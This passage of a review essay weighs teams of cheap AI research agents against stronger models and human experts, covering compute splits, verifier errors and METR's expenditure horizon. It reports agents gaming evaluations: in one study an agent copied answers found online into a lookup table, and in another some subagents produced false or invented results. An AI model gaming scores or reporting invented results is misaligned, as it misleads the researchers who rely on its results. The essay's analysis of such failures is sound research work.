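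This comparison also applies to any choice between cheap attempts and better ones that cost more. Suppose both kinds vary equally in quality, and the better kind costs ten times as much. The table shows how much higher the better kind's average quality must be for it to give a higher expected best result for the same money.

| Budget, in cheap attempts | Advantage needed, in standard deviations |
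|---|---|
| 20 | 1.30 |
| 50 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 0.97 |
| 200 | 0.88 |
| 1,000 | 0.73 |

As the budget grows, a smaller advantage in quality is enough to justify paying more for each attempt. A company that already has thousands of attempts at one problem gains little from more of them, so it should spend extra money on making each attempt better. This holds only when the attempts address the same problem, the outcomes follow a bell curve, and the better attempts aren't so expensive that the company can afford just one.

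The bell curve often describes the scores poorly. It correctly predicted whether teams or individuals would win on 9 of the 12 tasks, but it usually overestimated the best of 100 individuals. On the advertising task, individuals averaged 62.0 with a standard deviation of 17.9, so the formula predicts a best score of about 107, although the highest possible score is 100. The actual figure was 77.3. Much of the spread came from runs that failed badly, which increase the standard deviation without improving the best attempt.

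On KDA Chunk Forward, one of the GPU programs, many of the individual agents scored just under 12, and the best of about 100 reached 11.8. Eight of the ten teams beat that score. Running many more individual agents would probably have produced more scores just under 12, because nearly all of their approaches were missing the same thing.

### Weak teams against a stronger model

Wang and colleagues also compared their agents with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model from OpenAI, at equal cost. Running one 27B agent for twelve hours cost about $18 on most tasks, so a team of ten cost about $180, roughly as much as one or two Sol agents. At a budget equal to the price of five Sol agents working alone, the teams of 27B agents did better on four of the eight tasks with enough Sol runs to compare.

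Eight weak teams reached 52.0 on the formal proof, while five Sol agents reached 47.9, even though one Sol agent beats one weak team. The weak teams also won on a geophysics task (29.0 to 19.7) and on the network task (86.9 to 84.6). Sol's scores were high but similar from run to run, so running it five times added little. Sol stayed ahead on the groundwater and advertising tasks, where its average was higher, and on the KDA program, where its results varied more and one run reached 20.2.

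The result depends on how the weak model is priced. Wang and colleagues priced it at a share of the cost of the GPUs it ran on. At the market price of its tokens, the weak model would have won on six of the eight tasks.

This comparison is the closest these studies come to the question in the LessWrong thread, and the result was about even. But it favours the weak agents in one respect, because the Sol agents worked alone, without a forum. A company that can put ten weak agents into a team can do the same with strong ones. Tests with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a stronger model than the 27B one, suggest that teamwork would help on some tasks but not others. DeepSeek teams clearly beat individual DeepSeek agents on the groundwater task and the KDA program. Individual agents did slightly better on the formal proof, and there was no real difference on three other tasks, usually because a single agent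 already came close to the best possible score.

Scoring solutions in this study was also very cheap. Apart from the GPU programs, most tasks needed only a few ordinary processors for it. Nearly all the money went to running the agents, so the study can't show what happens when each attempt also needs an expensive training run.

### How to split a fixed number of GPU-hours

In the next study, the agents did train models on GPUs, and the researchers had to decide how many agents should share the available time. Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, built a system for entering machine-learning competitions. It keeps a collection of solutions and gives each free subagent one to improve, or sometimes two to combine. Each subagent has its own H200 GPU. They tested the system on 30 past contests from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate prediction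 model. The score is a percentile, so a score of 70 means the system would have beaten about 70% of the human entries.

They ran 1, 2, 4 and 8 subagents for up to 72 hours and fitted a formula to the results. With *N* subagents working for *t* hours, the expected percentile is

*P* = 100 × *g* / (*g* + 1), where *g* = *α* × log₁₀(*γt* + 1) × log₁₀(*βN* + 1).

The fitted values are *α* = 0.973, *γ* = 2.631 and *β* = 4.854, and the formula explains 98% of the variation in the average results. More agents and more hours both help, but both have diminishing returns. If the budget is *C* GPU-hours, so that *N* × *t* = *C*, the best split makes *βN* equal to *γt*. The best number of subagents is therefore

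*N* = √(*γC* / *β*) ≈ 0.74 √*C*.

A company with four times the budget should use twice as many subagents and let each work twice as long. For 24 GPU-hours, the best split under the formula is four subagents working six hours each, with a predicted percentile of 61, compared with 57 for one subagent working for 24 hours. For 72 GPU-hours, the best split is six subagents working 12 hours each, with a predicted percentile of 69, compared with 63 for one subagent working for 72 hours.

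The square-root rule is reliable only for fairly small budgets. At about 118 GPU-hours, it gives eight subagents, the largest number tested. At 576 GPU-hours, the amount eight subagents used in 72 hours, it gives 18, which nobody tested. The formula may also overestimate the benefit of more subagents near the edge of its range. It predicts that going from four subagents to eight for 72 hours should raise the percentile from 74 to 78, but the measured values were 76.5 and 76.0, each with a standard error of about 3.4.

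The formula also assumes that enough agents or enough time would beat every human entry. The individual contests don't support this. In one on detecting toxic comments, eight subagents reached the 8th percentile after three hours and were still there after 72 hours.

A better model made more difference than more GPU time. After 24 hours with eight GPUs, the system reached a percentile of 71.8 with Google's Gemini 3.0. With the newer Gemini 3.1, it reached 71.7 after three hours, using an eighth as much GPU time. Some of this may be memorization, since many winning Kaggle solutions are public and could have been in both models' training data.

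### Building on earlier attempts

Eight GPUs gave little lasting benefit when every attempt started from scratch. Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested a system that kept the best solution from eight subagents working independently. It improved quickly at first but reached only 65.2 after 72 hours, compared with 76.0 for eight subagents that built on a shared collection of solutions. A single subagent with such a collection reached 63.5.

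They conclude that parallel agents need to share information. However, the independent subagents in their test also forgot their own earlier work after each submission. The test therefore shows that agents do better when they build on earlier attempts, but not how much of the benefit comes from seeing other agents' attempts.

Picking the best attempt also requires scores the company can trust. When each agent in this system measured its own results on test data it chose itself, the percentile after 72 hours was only 56.3. A bug in one agent's code produced a perfect score whatever the model predicted, and a search using this score would have kept ranking the broken solution first. Random errors in the scores also reduce the gain from picking the best attempt, by about 30% if the errors vary as much as the true quality of the attempts.

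More attempts also give agents more opportunities to cheat. The system beat the best published result on 11 of another set of 20 research tasks, but Hambardzumyan and colleagues checked the code by hand and found only six of those results were clean. In one case, the agent had found the correct answers online and built a lookup table from them.

### One long run or several short ones

A company could also give its whole budget to one agent and let it work for longer. On the network task in the study of parallel teams, this was a poor choice. A single agent averaged 52.0 after six hours and 52.7 after 12, while the better of two agents that each worked for six hours scored 57.6 on average.

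In *Fork-and-Flush*, Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) looked at why long runs stall. They started eight identical agents on one programming problem. The agents' best scores ranged from 68 to 100, and the gaps stayed large even after a lot of further work. A language model then compared the agents' solutions and placed similar ones close together on a map. Each agent tended to stay in one region, refining the kind of solution it had found early on.

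Their remedy combines one long run with several short ones. Four agents start from nothing, each with about 6% of the budget, and the one with the highest score continues alone. After a third of the budget, and again after two thirds, four new agents start from copies of the current agent's files but without its conversation history. Each again gets about 6%, and the best one continues. The new agents keep the useful work but can't see the reasoning that led to it, so they are more likely to try something else.

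On 13 tasks, Cai and colleagues compared this with one long run and with the best of four separate runs. They gave all three the same budget, which ranged from about $60 to $1,000 per run, and rescaled each task's scores to between 0 and 1 before averaging them.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| One long run | 0.47 |
| Best of four separate runs | 0.54 |
| Fork-and-flush | 0.78 |

Dividing the budget among four separate runs therefore helped only a little, because each run had a quarter of the time and the work of three went to waste. Fork-and-flush had the best average on 12 of the 13 tasks, but the rescaling makes some tiny differences look important. On one task the three averages were 72.59, 72.74 and 72.81. On two others, fork-and-flush about doubled the score.

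Cai and colleagues also tested the two parts of the method separately on 11 of the tasks. A single long run averaged 0.45. Periodically deleting the conversation raised this to 0.55, and running several continuations that kept the old conversation raised it to 0.57. Doing both raised it to 0.71. This is fairly direct evidence that attempts are more useful when they differ. In one run on a packing problem, three of the four new agents stayed close to the old solution and one switched to a very different approach. That run's final score was 93.9, compared with 84.6 for the median long run.

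Running the same agent several times helps only if its results vary, and how much they vary depends on the difficulty of the task. Cai and colleagues gave Qwen models of three sizes versions of a logic puzzle with 10 to 100,000 variables. Results varied most when a model did about half as well as a standard solver, and hardly at all when the puzzle was very easy or far too hard for the model. A swarm of weak agents should therefore help most on problems that one agent can partly solve, and little on problems far beyond that agent's ability, where the copies fail in much the same way.

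### What sharing adds

If small teams do well because their members share what they learn, it matters what they share and how. *AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) describes a team of nine agents. Three study past results and propose experiments, and six run them. The agents criticise each other's proposals before using compute to test them, keep a list of ideas that have failed, and form new groups when progress stops.

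They compared this team with a single agent that worked like Karpathy's autoresearch, again on training a small model with nanochat. The team needed 34 experiments to reach a test loss that the single agent reached after 65. Starting from the team's best model, the single agent found no improvements in 100 experiments, while the team found seven. On 24 biomedical prediction tasks, the team's average percentile was 74.4 and the single agent's was 66.1. Results differed so much between tasks that each average has a standard error of 6 or 7 points.

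Gao and colleagues gave both sides the same compute for experiments, but nine agents that discuss every proposal presumably use far more inference compute than one agent. The discussion may be worthwhile when experiments are expensive, because it removes weak ideas before they use any experiment compute. When an experiment costs $2, running it may be cheaper than discussing it.

Sharing findings can also make results worse. *AREAL-RSI* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of having four agents write fast GPU programs. The agents worked independently, shared their findings, or shared their findings while each approached the problem from a different angle. The table shows the final program's running time in milliseconds (lower is better) with two OpenAI models.

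| Model and task | Independent | Sharing | Sharing with different roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, L1P63 | 5.200 | 4.731 | 4.665 |
| GPT-6 Astra, L2P71 | 0.338 | 0.294 | 0.251 |
| GPT-6 Astra, L3P10 | 8.815 | 7.379 | 6.395 |
| GPT-6 Astra, L3P19 | 0.482 | 0.479 | 0.473 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, L1P63 | 11.944 | 15.633 | 10.498 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, L2P71 | 0.523 | 0.593 | 0.392 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, L3P10 | Failed | Failed | Failed |
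| GPT-5.6 Luna, L3P19 | 1.766 | 1.579 | 1.407 |

Sharing alone helped in five of the seven cases where the agents produced a working program. In the other two, both with the weaker model, it made the program 13% and 31% slower. Combining sharing with different roles worked best in all seven. Zhou and colleagues ran each arrangement only once and didn't match the compute exactly, so the smaller differences could be chance. But the pattern fits the other studies, where agents benefit from each other's findings as long as they don't all pursue the same idea.

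The evidence is mixed on whether a team needs a leader. Zhou and colleagues use a leading agent that gives advice and passes on useful findings, while each researcher agent still works on the whole problem. In the study of parallel teams, Wang and colleagues tried a stricter version in which one agent assigned all the work and the others couldn't talk to each other. On all three tasks they reported, these teams did worse than teams without a leader and even individuals, partly because the workers spent time waiting for instructions. The manager was the same small model as the workers, so the result is weak evidence about a top researcher directing many agents. It still suggests that such a researcher should let the agents see each other's results instead of relaying every message.

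In the same table, Astra's worst arrangement, four independent agents, produced a faster program than Luna's best arrangement on three tasks, and a working program on the fourth, where Luna had none. Organising Luna's agents better made their programs up to 25% faster than those of independent Luna agents, while switching the independent agents from Luna to Astra made their programs between 35% and 73% faster.

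## Judging results that no automatic test can score

A company can check whether a GPU program runs faster by timing it, but much of AI research has no test like this. Someone has to decide whether an experiment was fair, whether the idea or a lucky setting caused the gain, and whether the result is worth testing in a larger run. If most of the agents' work is bad, the company depends on this judge, who also makes mistakes, to find the few good results.

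### How many passes are false

Suppose a screen passes 90% of real improvements and 5% of duds, meaning ideas that don't help. The screen could be a small experiment, an AI reviewer or a quick look by a person. If a share *h* of all ideas are real, the share of passing ideas that are real is

0.9*h* / (0.9*h* + 0.05(1 − *h*)).

| Out of 1,000 ideas | 1% are real | 10% are real |
|---|---|---|
| Real ideas that pass | 9 | 90 |
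| Duds that pass | 49.5 | 45 |
| Share of passes that are real | 15% | 67% |
| Passes to check per real improvement | 6.5 | 1.5 |

About the same number of duds pass from both pools, but in the weaker pool they far outnumber the real improvements that pass. Each dud uses up a large confirming run or a senior researcher's time. If a researcher needs half an hour to judge each idea that passes, finding one real improvement takes 45 minutes in the better pool and more than three hours in the weaker one.

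This screen passes 90% of real ideas and 5% of duds, so it multiplies the odds that an idea that passes is real by 0.9 / 0.05 = 18. Odds of 1 to 99 become 18 to 99. If the screen passed only 0.5% of duds, it would multiply the odds by 180, which helps about as much as starting with ideas that are real ten times as often. A company can therefore make up for weak agents with a good enough judge.

An imperfect screen also changes the earlier cost comparison between agents ($100 an idea, 1% of them real) and top researchers ($10,000 an idea, 10% of them real). Suppose the screen is a $100 test and each idea that passes needs a confirming run that costs *C* dollars. The average cost of a confirmed improvement is then

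agents: (200 + 0.0585*C*) / 0.009 ≈ 22,200 + 6.5*C*

researchers: (10,100 + 0.135*C*) / 0.09 ≈ 112,200 + 1.5*C*

With this screen, the agents are cheaper only if a confirming run costs less than $18,000, which pays for about a hundred H100s for three days. If the screen were perfect, both sides would need exactly one confirming run per improvement, and the agents would be cheaper whatever that run cost.

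### Why more attempts stop helping

If a screen rejects an agent's answer, the company can keep asking for another until one passes, which researchers call resampling. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) showed that resampling can raise accuracy only so far if the screen sometimes passes wrong answers. They took two sets of programming problems that had a few tests per problem, and checked the programs that passed against a much larger set of tests. Weaker models' passing programs failed the larger set more often than stronger models' did. If a strong model's first answers are right more often than a weak model's passing answers, the weak model can't catch up, however many attempts it makes.

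Their formal model shows how this happens. Some tasks are easy and some are hard, and an attempt succeeds with probability *r*, which is higher for easy tasks. The verifier passes every correct answer and a share *f* of wrong ones. It therefore rejects an attempt with probability

*β* = (1 − *f*)(1 − *r*),

and it rejects *k* attempts in a row with probability *β*^*k*. Hard tasks survive many rejections much more often than easy ones, so each rejection makes it more likely that the task is hard, and a passing answer to a hard task is more likely to be wrong.

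For Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, Stroebl and colleagues estimated that 58% of tasks were easy. The model solved easy tasks 87% of the time and hard ones 13% of the time, and 25% of wrong answers passed the tests. The table shows the results of their formula for these values.

| First answer to pass | Chance that the task is hard, before this attempt | Chance that the passing answer is correct |
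|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 42% | 84% |
| Second attempt | 83% | 58% |
| Third attempt | 97% | 42% |
| Much later | Almost 100% | 37% |

If a false pass does as much harm as a correct answer does good, the company should stop after two attempts, because a third is more likely to produce a false pass than a correct answer. If a false pass does ten times as much harm, the company shouldn't use the model at all. Even unlimited attempts would only raise the share of tasks with a correct answer from 56% to 72%, which is less than a model that solves 75% on its first try.

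The experiments gave similar results. When the penalty for a false pass was four times the value of a correct answer, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models compared. But these were short programming tasks with weak tests, and the process stopped at the first answer that passed. A proof checker passes only correct proofs, so it doesn't limit the number of useful attempts in this way. This makes formal mathematics a good field for large numbers of weak agents.

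Later work points the same way. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), which studies mathematical reasoning, gives the chance that a passing answer is false as

(1 − *α*)*ε* / *ρ*,

where *α* is the chance that an attempt is correct, *ε* is the share of wrong answers that pass, and *ρ* is the share of all answers that pass. Suppose a verifier passes every correct answer and only 0.5% of wrong ones. If one attempt in five passes, about 2% of the passes are false. If one in a hundred passes, about half are. When human experts checked real passing answers, the false share rose with the number of attempts needed to get a pass. AI judges underestimated the verifier's errors, so a company can't safely use another language model to find out how good its verifier is.

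A company could also require an idea to pass two different screens. If both were like the one in the first example and made independent mistakes, about 77% of the ideas that passed both would be real, even in the pool where only 1% are. In practice, two screens often make the same mistakes. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) describes how to divide a budget between making attempts and checking them, taking this correlation into account. *FUSE* (2026) covers a related problem. A verifier may be good on some questions and poor on others, and the company often has no known answers to show which.

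### Two unpublished research questions

In all these studies, researchers could eventually find out which answers were right. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on work that only an expert can judge. The study used one research question from each of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the findings. One question was whether people can control a language model's personality traits by changing its internal numbers directly. The other was how to build an alarm that goes off when a model that makes predictions from tables of data becomes much less accurate on new data. The papers' authors reviewed the agents' results as they would review a conference paper.

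Each project ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had $3,000 for model use, along with chip time for experiments and full internet access. People stepped in only to fix a software bug, extend the five-day deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing.

The agents did all the engineering. They fixed crashing GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments and double-checked the work of their subagents, catching five false or invented results. Before the experiment, nine of eleven collaborators expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The original authors also praised the agents' reading of earlier research and thought the agents' first ideas resembled their own, but they clearly rejected both papers.

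| Original authors' scores | Personality traits | Alarm for table models |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, out of 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity, out of 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Significance, out of 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Originality, out of 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Overall, out of 6 | 2 | 1 |

The reviewers objected to mistakes that an automatic score would probably have missed. In the personality project, the agent trained the model on text typical of a trait, then measured the trait mainly by counting words typical of it. The reviewer pointed out that this could be circular, because the training itself would make those words more frequent. An agent trying to increase that score could have reported steady progress without learning much about personality.

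In the other project, the agent tried several signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no internal signal could work. The reviewer knew from his own research that those particular signals fail, but called the conclusion "a huge leap". The agent had considered and rejected six approaches within 14 hours. It had more than 100 hours left but never changed its basic approach again.

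Both agents began with their most ambitious ideas and dropped them after small tests, often on artificial or hand-picked data. A judge that wrongly rejects good ideas does little harm if the agents can quickly produce others that are just as good. These agents' later ideas were narrower and less interesting, so each wrong rejection did more harm.

### Why self-review did not rescue the papers

A separate subagent reviewed each of the agents' drafts, seeing only the finished paper and the conference's review form. The agents could also use three outside AI review tools. The subagent accepted none of the drafts in about fifteen rounds, and it identified many of the problems that the original authors later raised.

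But the reviews listed serious problems alongside many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally important. They added caveats and made smaller claims instead of redesigning the experiments or starting again. Most of the reviews were also too positive, with a rating of "weak reject" for a paper the experts thought was far from acceptable. One outside tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave that verdict too much weight.

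As Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge, the experiment can't show whether a company could run many such projects and let the AI reviewer pick the best. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. To choose among a hundred papers, the reviewer would also have to recognise a good one.

Without a reliable AI reviewer, people have to read the papers, and that can cost more than producing them. Each Opus project used less than $1,500 of its $3,000 model budget. A proper review takes an expert days, and two eight-hour days at $200 an hour cost $3,200. At that rate, a hundred projects would need 200 days of expert time. The reviewers in this study had also already spent months answering the same question, which a company's reviewers would rarely have done. Human review is already a bottleneck for code at Anthropic, and open-ended research is harder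 to judge.

### How far two case studies go

Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents succeed at open-ended research. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues also point out that some of their own team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of human control, which could have influenced the design or their reading of the logs. They released the reviews and many of the project files so that others can check their work.

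The study's design may also have made the agents look worse than they are. They had to produce a paper and couldn't report that they had found nothing worth publishing. The software that ran them also crashed repeatedly, and each restart lost some of the agent's work. But the project with 14 restarts failed in much the same way as the one with five.

The researchers repeated the alarm project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex to check whether the original model or software had caused the failures. This agent found a real-world dataset, whereas the first had relied mostly on artificial changes to the data. Otherwise, it had most of the same problems. It used up its $3,000 budget in just over two days, mostly on trying different ideas, which left only a few hundred dollars for writing the paper. This makes it less likely that one model or one piece of software caused the failures, but it is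 only one more run on the same question.

The researchers plan to test newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5. They don't know how much progress at AI companies depends on open-ended research. If most of that progress comes from improving known scores, the agents' failures here would matter less.

### Predicting which ideas will work

A large pool of weak proposals would be much more useful if something could pick out the promising ones before anyone tested them. According to *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026), most research agents still test every candidate, and some developers avoid using a language model's judgement because models often assess themselves unreliably.

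Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested whether training could help a model predict which of two research ideas would work better. Both ideas in a pair had the same goal, such as getting past a chatbot's safety rules, and the model had to choose the one that would do better on a set of benchmarks. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs from older papers and let it read related research. It then chose correctly in 77% of 1,585 newer pairs, while ordinary models did about as well as guessing. The scoring was strict, though, because each model saw every pair twice, with the ideas in a different order, and had to choose correctly both times.

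On 45 pairs about language models, the trained system got 29 right (64.4%) and the majority vote of five experts got 22 right (48.9%). A difference of seven pairs could be partly luck. When Wen and colleagues chose the best expert on each topic after seeing the results, those experts got 27 right, almost as many as the system. The vote is therefore better evidence about typical specialists than about the few people with the best research taste.

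The most relevant test used 35 unpublished ideas that researchers had already tried out, some written by an AI. The system's accuracy was 63.6%. The sample is small, but it is a better guide than published ideas to how the system would do on a pool of agents' proposals, because published ideas have usually passed several human filters.

If this accuracy carried over to single ideas, the predictor would pass 64% of real improvements and 36% of duds. That would multiply the odds that an idea is a real improvement by about 1.8 and raise the hit rate from 1% to 1.8%. In the earlier example, where every idea that passes gets one reliable test, agents would then be cheaper than researchers when a test costs up to about $1,800, instead of $1,000. With 77% accuracy, the limit would be about $4,200. Top researchers wouldn't gain from the predictor at these prices, because it would discard too many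 ideas that cost $10,000 each. Prediction therefore helps agents more, because their ideas are cheap, but even the 77% predictor is a much weaker filter than the screen that multiplies the odds by 18.

### Learning from past experiments

A company also has records of its own experiments, which could make predictions more accurate. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, collected 2,653 experiments that had used 171,862 H100 GPU-hours. They asked Claude Opus 5 to predict how much each new change would help, with and without records of earlier experiments of the same kind. On a scale where 0 means the predicted order had no relation to the real one and 1 means a perfect match, the average score across five kinds of experiment rose from 0.51 without records to 0.77 with them.

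They then had Claude choose three of 16 candidates to run. The table shows the gap between the best of those three and the best of all 16, as a share of the average gap from choosing at random.

| Kind of experiment | Average GPU-hours per experiment | Shortfall without records | Shortfall with records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a small language model from scratch | 18 | 21% | 5% |
| Training a diffusion language model | 72 | 29% | 4% |
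| Teaching mathematics from another model's answers | 37 | 55% | 33% |
| Reinforcement learning for coding | 407 | 53% | 20% |
| Making a model run faster | 16 | 84% | 59% |

The savings are largest where experiments are expensive. At $2.40 per GPU-hour, a coding experiment costs about $980, so running three candidates instead of 16 saves about $12,700. Claude used 34 earlier coding experiments, which would have cost about $33,000 to run, less than the savings from three such choices.

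Records also mattered more than the choice of model. In one comparison of 13 language models, the weakest with records predicted slightly better than the strongest without them. Records from other kinds of training also helped, but less, and they can mislead. A simpler statistical method predicted that a version of the Muon optimiser would improve nanochat, because similar changes had helped elsewhere. But nanochat already used Muon, and the change made the model worse, as Claude had predicted even without records.

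This is a modest argument for running many cheap experiments, because even the failures help researchers choose later ones. Wang and colleagues recommend keeping records of experiments that didn't improve results. But most of their models had fewer than 200 million parameters, and the largest had about seven billion, so it's unclear whether the same records would help predict results at frontier scale. Claude was also predicting scores that a program could measure. It might have predicted the word count in the personality project very well without noticing that the count was a poor measure of personality.

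Models can also help after an experiment has started. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol was shown groups of training runs that had used 20% of their budget and forecast which run in each group would finish best. On two sets of pretraining runs, continuing only its choice used 33.5% and 42.6% less training compute than continuing the current leaders, and came almost as close as possible to the best final result. The model had been given a description of how the runs differed, so it could predict changes that the early results didn't yet show. On fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, its forecasts were no better than keeping the runs that were already ahead.

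## Agents and human experts as budgets grow

Most of the experiments described so far compared agents with other agents. A few have tested agents and human experts on the same problem and measured how much each achieved with a given amount of time or money.

### RE-Bench

In late 2024, METR published RE-Bench, seven machine-learning research tasks that include speeding up a GPU program, repairing a model with damaged embeddings (the numbers that represent words) and fine-tuning a model to answer questions. Human experts made 71 eight-hour attempts. According to the certification provider AI CERTs, agents and experts had the same number of GPU-hours and were scored the same way. The agents ran on OpenAI's o1-preview and on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model whose price the optimist used in the LessWrong thread.

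With two hours for each task, the best agents scored higher than the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead. With 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the agents. This is probably because people need the first hours to understand the problem, while agents start quickly but soon run out of useful ideas. Each expert attempt lasted eight hours, so the experts' 32-hour score is the best of four attempts and doesn't show what one expert could do in 32 hours of continuous work.

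Newer models score much higher. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports an average score of 1.27 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 1.04 for the earlier Gemini 3 Pro, on a scale where 1 matches the human reference solutions. In one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro cut the running time of a fine-tuning script from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 for the human reference solution. The 2024 crossing therefore no longer describes current agents. But the model card's figures are single scores rather than scores at several budgets, so they don't show whether experts with more time would still overtake the agents.

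Google DeepMind doesn't treat a score above 1 as a sign that AI can automate research. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) put Gemini 3 Pro "substantially below" the level at which the company would issue an early warning about AI research ability.

### The expenditure horizon

In July 2026, METR proposed using the crossing point itself as a measure of an agent's ability. An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which people with the same money would achieve the same improvement. With less money, the agent achieves more, and with more money, people do. If people need *c* dollars for each 1% of improvement, and an agent that has spent *x* dollars has achieved an improvement of *A*(*x*) percent, the horizon is the value of *x* at which

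*A*(*x*) = *x* / *c*.

METR tried this on the nanoGPT speedrun. To estimate *c*, it interviewed two people who had set many of the records. They estimated that six of their records, which together made training 9.8% faster, had taken about 142 hours, or 14 hours per 1%. METR also had a language model estimate the hours behind every record from the code. Corrected for the model's tendency to guess too low, its estimate was about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, that comes to $2,400 per 1%, which METR rounded to $2,500.

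Most of those hours went into ideas that failed. For one record, a contributor spent about three days trying about 30 ideas, and only one worked.

METR then ran agents with six different models, starting from a record of 85.56 seconds set in March 2026. Each agent had 32 H100s and could spend up to $10,000 on tokens and chips over five days. The apparent progress of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR repeated the measurements, so their horizon was $0. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. The two best were Claude Opus 4.8, whose final program was about 1.5% faster than the starting record, and GPT-5.5, whose program was about 1% faster. METR considers a speedup of this size equal to one or two human contributions.

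METR's calculations for three values of *c* show that the horizon depends heavily on the estimated cost of human work. Dividing each horizon by *c* gives the improvement at that horizon.

| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Horizon, Opus 4.8 | Improvement at that point | Horizon, GPT-5.5 | Improvement at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | 0.12% | $160 | 0.16% |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | 1.32% | $2,300 | 0.92% |
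| $10,000 | $14,400 | 1.44% | $9,400 | 0.94% |

The table also shows how quickly the agents' progress levelled off. Opus 4.8 gained 1.32% with its first $3,300 and another 0.12 percentage points with the next $11,100. (METR planned to spend at most $10,000 on a run, so the $14,400 total may assume that the curve stays nearly flat.) Even if METR has badly misjudged the cost of human work, spending more on these agents would have achieved very little.

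### Small and large budgets

Even if an agent can beat a person for $1,000, a company won't get much further by running it ten times. METR explains this by comparing the work to picking apples. Agents can reach only the lower apples, so once they have picked those, another agent of the same ability finds little left. People work more slowly but can also reach the higher ones. On this account, fifty copies of an agent working on one problem would sooner reach the point where progress levels off, but wouldn't get much beyond it.

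But the horizon applies to each problem separately, so whether a large budget favors agents depends on how many separate problems it covers. The fifty agents in the LessWrong thread cost about $400,000 a year, which is more than 120 times the horizon of Opus 4.8. A company that spent all of it on the speedrun would do far better to pay people. But a company with 120 unrelated programs to speed up, each as difficult as the speedrun, could spend $3,300 on each and never pay agents for work that people would do more cheaply.

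Very small budgets favor agents even more than METR's figures suggest. One contributor spent about 70 hours on a first record, mostly learning the program and the contest's procedures. At $150 an hour, that is $10,500, three times the horizon of Opus 4.8. METR's $2,500 is the price of work by people who already know the problem, and a company can rarely hire such a person for just two days.

A company saves the most by switching from agents to people before the horizon. Suppose an agent achieves a 1% improvement for $500 and another 0.2% for the next $2,500. Its horizon is $3,000, because people would also charge $3,000 for a 1.2% improvement. A company that stops the agent after $500 saves $2,000, because people would have charged $2,500 for the 1% improvement. If it runs the agent until the horizon, it saves nothing. METR calls the amount saved by switching at the best point the "cost saving"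 and notes that it can be much smaller than the horizon.

The comparison looks worse for the agents in GPU time than in money. One contributor spent about $3,000 on GPUs for 18 records, or roughly $170 each. Contributors often worked on a single H100 or a free online GPU and used an eight-GPU machine only for the final tests. One of them told METR, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." In most of the agents' runs, chips made up 70–90% of the cost. A $10,000 run would use at least $7,000 of chip time to match one or two human contributions, which is at least 20 times as much per contribution. This nearly reverses the situation in the thread, where the agents had one GPU each and the top researchers had thousands.

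Part of this gap comes from METR's set-up, which kept all 32 chips available to each agent at all times. METR thinks a more efficient set-up would make the runs much cheaper but probably wouldn't increase the largest improvement the agents found.

### METR's warnings

The estimate of human cost is uncertain and probably too low. It leaves out work by the researchers whose papers inspired some records, and time spent thinking and talking about ideas in general. One contributor put this background time at about 500 hours over a year. That is about 28 hours for each of that person's 18 records, more than the average of 24 hours that contributors reported for the six records. Counting this time would make human work about twice as expensive and lengthen the agents' horizons.

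The agents' improvements also look better than they are. The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted changes worth about 60% of Opus 4.8's improvement and 50% of GPT-5.5's. Some of the other changes depended too closely on the contest's exact target. The maintainer described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and thought it less useful for other models. But the maintainer's favorite change was a better way to load the training data, which GPT-5.5 found by studying where the program lost time.

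METR expects the horizon to be shorter on problems where other agents have already made the easy improvements, and its starting record included some changes by AI. The measure also works badly when progress comes in rare breakthroughs, because nobody can say what the next 1% should cost. It covers only agents that work alone, and an expert who uses agents may do better than either an expert or agents alone, although METR notes that AI tools can also make people less productive.

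At some point the horizon will stop being defined. It exists only because an agent's progress slows down faster than people's. If an agent stays ahead at every budget, the two curves never cross. METR writes that if this became true across frontier AI research, AI would have automated that research by many definitions. One could then compare the price of a 1% improvement from agents with the price from people.

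### Nine agents and a weak teacher

Two studies from Anthropic appear to show agents far ahead of people. Both are about alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as their developers intend. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents a problem that resembles people supervising an AI system smarter than themselves. A small model labels training examples and makes some mistakes. A model eight times as large has to learn from these labels, and the agents look for a training method that makes it almost as good as if the labels had been correct. The score is the share of the performance gap that the method recovers,

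(*S* − *W*) / (*C* − *W*),

where *S* is the larger model's performance with the method, *W* is the small model's performance, and *C* is the larger model's performance after training on correct labels.

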